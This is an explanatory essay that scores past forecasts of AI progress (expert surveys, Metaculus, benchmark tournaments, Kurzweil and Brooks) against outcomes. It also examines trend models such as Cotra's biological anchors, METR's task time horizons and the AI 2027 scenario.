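Laundry is the best evidence that the physical forecasts were too optimistic, because several companies spent years trying to automate folding clothes, while nobody may have tried very hard to build a LEGO robot. Two of those companies, Seven Dreamers and FoldiMate, had closed by the end of 2021 without a successful product. NEO still folded clothes slowly in its press trial, even with a person controlling it. The only other task that needed a robot body, a 5-kilometre street race against the fastest human runners, was forecast for about 2028 and tests running rather than manual dexterity.

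Grace and colleagues compared answers from newer surveys with those from 2016 on 18 tasks. Researchers gave later dates for 15 of them, even though AI was by then ahead of schedule on some. This is partly because the survey method can't produce a date in the past. If researchers in 2016 expected a poker program by 2020, any date from a 2022 survey has to be later, even if the program already exists. The forecast for mathematics moved earlier instead. In 2016 researchers thought it would take about 43 years before AI could routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top journals, and by 2023 they thought it would take 22, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

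HLMI and full automation both include physical work, so neither can arrive before robots have dexterous hands. Researchers have been too pessimistic about digital work and too optimistic about physical work. A single forecast date combines both errors, so it could turn out to be right just because they cancelled out.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute left physical work out when it asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. An AI system counts as AGI if it meets three conditions:

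- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is demanding. A system that did the work of an average lawyer, accountant and engineer would not meet it, nor would one that outdid the best people in every desk job but one. The price limit is more generous, since few customers would pay five times a professional's wage for the same work. The definition also differs from most in requiring a product that people can buy, so it combines the two dates of the two-stage forecast into one.

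Panel members estimated the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put this chance at 80%. Members also estimated the year in which the panel would reach this agreement, if it did. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

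The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. They also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, again assuming it happens this century. If the chance rises steadily between those years, the overall figure reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is only approximate because it treats medians from different questions as though one person had given them.

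That is 15 years later than the 2042 date in the latest AI Impacts survey, even though the panel's definition leaves out the robots. The other conditions may explain some of the gap, and people may take a while to agree that AGI exists. The panel also includes people from outside AI research, who may expect slower progress.

People can also misreport the answers to questions about what a panel will think. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's first results, said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario. The institute made a correction after a commenter objected that the announcement misrepresented the answers. A share differs from a probability, since someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most of them will.

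### Wide disagreement behind a precise average

Surveys show how much experts disagree. Half of the panel's forecast for the year of AGI lies between 2039 and 2065, even assuming it arrives this century. Sarma and colleagues cite a question in the panel's 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

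The Cybernews survey differs even more from the panel's forecasts. Besides the 22.3% who said AGI existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or expected it by 2031, whereas the panel's answers imply only a 20% chance by 2039. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* treats the claim that AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about the definition. The sample is also small. The 22.3% represents 23 people, and even with a random sample of researchers, the true figure could easily be from 15% to 30%.

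A large sample solves only part of this problem. The 2023 AI Impacts chart has a narrower band of uncertainty around its average than the 2022 chart, but Grace and colleagues caution that the band narrowed because more people replied, not because they agreed more. A narrower band means that the survey measured average opinion more precisely, but that opinion may still be wrong.

There is little reason to expect the survey's forecast to be close. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, however much they know about current systems. Grace calls the survey's forecasts "rough estimates" and sees them mainly as a reason to look into the questions more carefully. Researchers who were asked the same question about 15 months apart gave forecasts of 2060 and then 2047. If both are treated as predictions of when HLMI will arrive, at least one must be wrong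 by six and a half years or more.

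## Forecasts scored against outcomes

Nobody can score the survey forecasts of HLMI yet, but many forecasts about smaller steps in AI have passed their deadlines. They concern test scores, prices and single achievements, and most covered no more than a few years. The forecasters gave specific numbers, so other people could check the forecasts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If Ann gives an 80% chance to each of five events and four of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated, at least on this tiny sample.

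The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose Ann gives each of five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. Her squared gap is 0.04 (0.2²) for each of the four that happened and 0.64 (0.8²) for the one that didn't, so her score is 0.16.

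Bob was certain that all five events would happen. He scores 0 on four and 1 on the fifth, for an average of 0.20, so his overconfidence gives him a worse score than Ann's. Carol gave 95% to the four events that happened and 10% to the one that didn't, and scores 0.004. Ann was well calibrated, but Carol was much better at distinguishing the events that would happen from the one that wouldn't.

Some newer results use a reversed scale. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in March 2026. The index runs from 0 to 100%, with coin-flip guessing at 50% and perfect foresight at 100%. On either scale, scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones.

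### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, which offered prize money for them. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using Metaculus's combined forecast at the time each question closed.

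The answers were numbers, so Prieto used a log score, which is higher when a forecaster puts more probability near the right value. Spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The combined forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. Forecasts made about two years ahead were about as accurate as those made less than a year ahead.

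Taken together, the forecasts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. But this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out:

- Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.
- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but this could be chance.

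When the forecasts were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. The true value fell below the 10th percentile of the predicted distribution more often than it fell between the 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

The errors about computing power and papers may be weak evidence about AI. Some questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Prieto also pointed out that most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or very soon after.

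### MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad

The best-known underestimates come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021 on the forecasting site Hypermind. The blog Planned Obsolescence compared the contest's forecasts for June 2022 with the actual results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, they expected the best score to rise from about 7% to 13% and thought anything over 20% was extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%.

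Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. A year later, he forecast the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him.

Other forecasters were still too cautious in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest that ran from June to October that year, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

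| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

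Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and cautious forecasts score well on those. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The question remains open, but these forecasts already look much too low. If the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured has held, a leading model in 2026 costs more than that. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post found that the experts had started with much higher figures, then lowered them after discussion with the other participants.

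### The expert panel and the 2025 survey

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" AI progress.

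A reader pointed out that this result came from only 15 problems. It looks more dramatic as a percentage than as a list of solved problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total.

The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI will be able to complete. METR, an American research group, estimates this length for a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, close to the panel's year-end forecast, on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

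Forecasters in another survey predicted benchmark scores more accurately. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
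| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
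| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some forecasters had more recent information than the table suggests. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72% by the time the survey organisers updated their figures. The forecasts for these two benchmarks are therefore less impressive than they look.

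SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters overestimating benchmark scores, but flawed tests may explain part of the error. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in early 2026 and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of the audited problems rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that solved all the others might still score only about 84%.

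An outdated starting figure explains only part of the error in the revenue forecasts. The survey gave forecasters a figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling Epoch AI's estimate gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. Treated as one person's forecasts, the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question, but three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

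### Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them in random order. One volunteer graded all 172, and the others graded as many as they could. The volunteers counted a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011.

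Of their 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often two volunteers agreed about the same statement. In a less careful exercise, a separate group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded 57% as false or weakly false. The result therefore depends partly on who does the grading.

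The score depends much more on whether the forecaster is involved in the grading. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Graders could disagree about his prediction that people would harvest idle computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Volunteers did lend their computers to research projects, so a generous grader might accept it, but a strict one would want to know whether the network had a brain's capacity.

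Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific predictions ten years ahead, and took it as support for Kurzweil's method of extending trends in computing. But they doubted that he learned from his mistakes, because he had such a high opinion of his own results. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so his calibration can't be checked. Nobody knows how many of these predictions an ordinary computer engineer would have got right in 1999.

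His predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong ran a similar exercise in 2020, and the volunteers judged more than half of the predictions false. Both sets come from the same book, so this is some evidence that predictions are less accurate twenty years ahead than ten, although the later predictions were also bolder.

### Brooks grades himself

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and he has graded them in public every year since. In mid-2026 he settled seven more, some of them 18 months early, which left 19 open (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

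Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if it happens sooner. He predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. He now thinks it is "much, much further away" and counts the prediction as correct. He also calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic but expects to mark them "not wrong" when those dates arrive. These results show that he was right to doubt people who promised such things sooner, but they don't show that he knew when the events would happen.

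His predictions that something would happen *by* a certain year are a harder test, and two of them were too optimistic, even though he is a sceptic. He expected space-tourism flights just above the atmosphere to run more than once a week by 2026, and they don't. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but thinks that prediction is in "grave danger".

Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis shows the risk of letting forecasters grade themselves. He predicted that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city would come no earlier than 2032. Most people would say that Waymo already runs one. Brooks objects that remote staff still help the cars. He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what people had promised. He has a point about the cars,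 but he introduced the category about seven years after making the predictions. An independent grader would probably mark his taxi prediction wrong.

Brooks has also relaxed a definition in a way that made one of his predictions harder to get right. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he now counts services with remote help as driverless. He declared the prediction correct early because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 during 2027. Waymo had reached 15 by September 2026, so it would need to slightly more than triple its number of cities. Brooks will probably be right, but he didn't need to settle the question before the deadline.

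### Which way forecasts go wrong

The scored forecasts suggest that people underestimate progress on AI benchmarks and overestimate progress in physical machines. The evidence on benchmarks is fairly strong, since all six of the 2021 and 2022 tournament forecasts described above were too low. In the 2025 survey, two of the five forecasts were too low, two were nearly exact and one was too high. The errors aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised most of the scores. But the results suggest that people who follow AI closely have become better at predicting benchmark progress.

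The best evidence about physical machines comes from the 2022 tournament, because the same people forecast both AI and climate technology. They underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were 32 to 60 times the actual amount. Similarly, language tasks came sooner, and robotics later, than the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected.

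Forecasts of robots are harder to judge because few forecasting tournaments have included questions about them. Most of the failed predictions about household robots and driverless cars come from inventors and company leaders, who have reasons to be optimistic. But humanoid robot shipments passed the RoboticsTomorrow forecast about six years early, and Brooks probably predicted driverless taxis too late.

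A forecast's accuracy may depend as much on who makes it as on its subject. jessicata, who reviews published AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, graded 11 about 2025. Eight of them overestimated progress, though nearly all were about software. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but the best score was 37.2%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and none did. The only clear underestimate was jessicata's own prediction about a word puzzle, which newer models solved.

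jessicata notes that such lists favour people who expect a lot from AI, as older catalogues of predictions did. So a reader could come away from a list of public statements thinking that forecasters exaggerate, and from a tournament thinking that they are too timid.

People also disagree about how to grade forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this false and didn't think the number of lines was a relevant measure, but a commenter thought counting lines was a natural reading of what he said. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the company's newly merged code in May 2026, so Amodei's forecast was probably too early even for his own company.

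jessicata's list includes a prediction for 2026 by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought it "very likely" that a data centre of at least one gigawatt would be fully operational before the middle of the year. The largest in Epoch AI's September ranking was about 946 megawatts, so the prediction narrowly missed. The physical project was again slower than expected.

### Can short-term scores tell us about 2045?

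Ideally, readers would judge a forecast for 2045 by how well earlier twenty-year forecasts have done. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that they were often too vague to score. Most gave no probabilities. Even when forecasts were precise, there was usually no simple method to compare them with, so he couldn't tell whether they had been difficult to get right.

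A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong but close. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check because it is unclear which machines would count. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true with Deep Blue in 1997.

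Short-term forecasts can be vague too. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours with 50% success, but only tasks of about three hours with 80% success. Whether his forecast was right depends on the success rate an employer needs.

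One solution is to name a judge. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but forecasters are partly predicting Bostrom's opinion.

People who forecast well over two years may also forecast well over twenty. There is some evidence that forecasting skill extends to events most of a year away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

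Beyond that, the evidence is thin. The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of the experts he studied "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked at the figures and found a smaller decline than this claim had led him to expect. Most of the questions in Tetlock's later project, which identified the superforecasters, covered only the next one to six months.

Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions a more encouraging result, published in 2023, in which experts who forecast slow-moving changes in world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. Lower scores are better, but they are easy to get when events are rare. If only 7% of the possible changes took place, someone who forecast 7% every time would score 0.065 without knowing anything about any particular country. Forecasts of slow-moving changes also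 don't test how well people predict a break with the past, which the arrival of strong AI would be.

Sempere also argues that short-term forecasting may teach the wrong habits. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who always says 2%, and there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years. Even over a very long period, their Brier scores barely differ, averaging 0.0200 for the person who says 0% and 0.0196 for the person who says 2%.

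Direct comparisons haven't found a link between short-term accuracy and long-term views. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later. Sempere adds that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects much more from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. A good two-year record is therefore a reason to trust someone's next two-year forecast, but it is very little help in judging their forecast for 2045.

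AI forecasters may eventually help test long-range forecasts. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, developers can give an AI only the information available at some past date and check its forecasts against what happened next. In principle, they could test twenty-year forecasts this way without waiting twenty years. But they would need a model whose training data didn't reveal the outcomes, and the training data of today's leading models includes a great deal about the past twenty years.

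### How Metaculus's date has moved

Metaculus's forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored until it does, but the site records how they change. The table gives the date by which its forecasters saw a 50% chance of AGI. The first three rows come from 80,000 Hours, which has updated its article on the subject, and the last comes from Metaculus's list of questions.

| When people forecast | 50% chance by | Years away |
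|---|---|---|
| Around 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 |

The forecast date for AGI moved about forty years earlier over roughly four years, then slipped by about two years, then moved slightly earlier again. The first change suggests that forecasters were slow to react to progress in language models, since anyone who expects to move their date earlier next year should move it now. The small delay after 2024 at least suggests that they don't treat every new model as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

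Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, for which the forecast date in July 2026 was August 2028. The harder question also requires the system to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions. This requirement probably accounts for some of the four-year gap between the two dates, and if forecasters are still too optimistic about robots, the later date is more likely to be too early.

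## Trend models checked against what happened

Metaculus's date moves whenever its forecasters change their minds, often for unknown reasons. Trend models are easier to check because they calculate a date from stated growth rates and thresholds, each of which others can compare with newer data years before that date arrives.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when developers would be able to afford to train "transformative AI". She defined this as a model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. Strong AI might take years to have that effect, or never have it.

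Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. She used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", which Epoch AI describes in a summary of her report. The lowest is the computing a human brain does from birth to age 32. The highest is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved, which she put at about ten trillion times as much.

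Three of the other anchors are for a neural network that does as much computing per second as a brain. They differ in how long it takes to find out whether a change to the network improved it. This takes about a second for a program that predicts the next word. It may take years for one that plans a company's strategy, so testing each change to that program takes far more computing. Cotra considered this waiting time the largest uncertainty in her report.

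She then projected when somebody could pay for the training. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the biggest economy's GDP. Her weighted average of the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

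Two years later she moved it to 2040, with about a 15% chance by 2030 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Her main reason was that she no longer thought a model had to do almost any job a remote worker does. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the systems that did it would soon build ones that could do the other jobs.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how her inputs compare with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025:

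- Her growth rate for spending was close.
- Her growth rate for computing per dollar was also close, although Cotra found in 2022 that her starting figure was almost ten times too low.
- She left out the length of training runs, which developers have increased.
- She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200%.

The last error was by far the largest. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody can directly optimise a model that doesn't exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model.

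Forecasters multiply the growth in computing by the growth in efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute". Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions implied it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The table compares the two rates by projecting each forward, unchanged, from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's weight | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
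|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

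Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. Her median is later than most of the dates in the 3.6-fold column because she expected growth to slow after 2025. The later dates in the last column are almost certainly still too early, since reaching the evolution anchor by 2037 would take about three billion times as much physical computing as GPT-3. The lifetime anchor's date has passed without transformative AI, which is some evidence against that anchor. The other anchors are guesses that no data can check yet.

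Alexander concludes that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. Since 2050 hasn't arrived, he is comparing her forecast with what well-informed people now expect, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, which argues for much earlier dates. The data show that she was wrong about algorithms but don't establish when transformative AI will come, especially by a definition that requires the world economy to grow ten times as fast.

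Critics had found the weak point early. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its complexity, depended on one or two growth rates, and mentioned, almost as an aside, that the evidence for the algorithms rate was thin. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for rates that nobody knew precisely.

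Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended the model in 2023 to include AI that helps with AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he divided research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. His extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth rates for the inputs into Davidson's model, which moved the date to 2030, a larger shift than the extension had made.

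### METR's task time horizon

Cotra's model measures what goes into AI, while METR measures what comes out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

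p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number b determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

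Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a very gentle slope, with b about 0.6. Taken literally, the curve gives Opus 4.6 a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 20 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

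The 50% horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the period. METR (2026) compared doubling times from its original set of 170 tasks with those from a revised set of 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's revision made progress since 2024 look about a fifth faster, mostly because the tasks were different. METR also tested fewer models and changed its testing software, but it found that the software change had little effect.

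METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. A horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so estimating it requires both shorter and longer tasks, and the best models now succeed at most of the long ones. The revised set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of them and used estimates for the rest. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

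### From twelve hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach it. Its 80% horizon is 70 minutes and would have to double 7.2 times. The table shows when each would reach a month if the trend continues, counting from February 2026.

| Success rate | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
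| 50% | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | June 2028 | April 2030 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 13 months at the faster rate and by two years at the slower one. The date also depends on the starting model. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in March 2026 gives a date for 80% success of February 2028 at the faster rate and July 2029 at the slower one.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made a similar calculation with a doubling time of 170 days, and projected 80% success on month-long tasks in about four years, or 2029. Its author thought AI research might speed up substantially at that point, but wasn't confident about extending the trend so far. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and expects it to slow from 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning, which trains a model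 by rewarding successful attempts, will take up a sizable share of computing budgets, so developers won't be able to keep expanding it as quickly.

A month-long horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't mean that AI can do a month of an employee's work. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR's human testers start with no background knowledge, as a new freelancer would. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks also leave out other people, tight resources and mistakes that can't be undone, and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR concedes much of this, and has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

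Human time is also a flawed measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

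This doesn't explain away the recent speed-up. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months, mostly across the easy stretch. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling every three and a half months across the harder stretch. If Fithian is right and the 12-hour figure is roughly correct, progress sped up more than the chart shows.

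At least one similar extrapolation has already been too cautious. A test called Think Fast measured the length of tasks that models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. A projection from data up to April 2026 had this time horizon passing 7 minutes by 2028 and reaching 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

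### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Alexander, Eli Lifland and others. It is a month-by-month story about the near future. In March 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has an AI that writes code better than its best engineers. Copies of it speed up the company's research, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every intellectual task.

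*AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. The authors graded their 2025 predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. After also adjusting for slowing growth, they put full automation of coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

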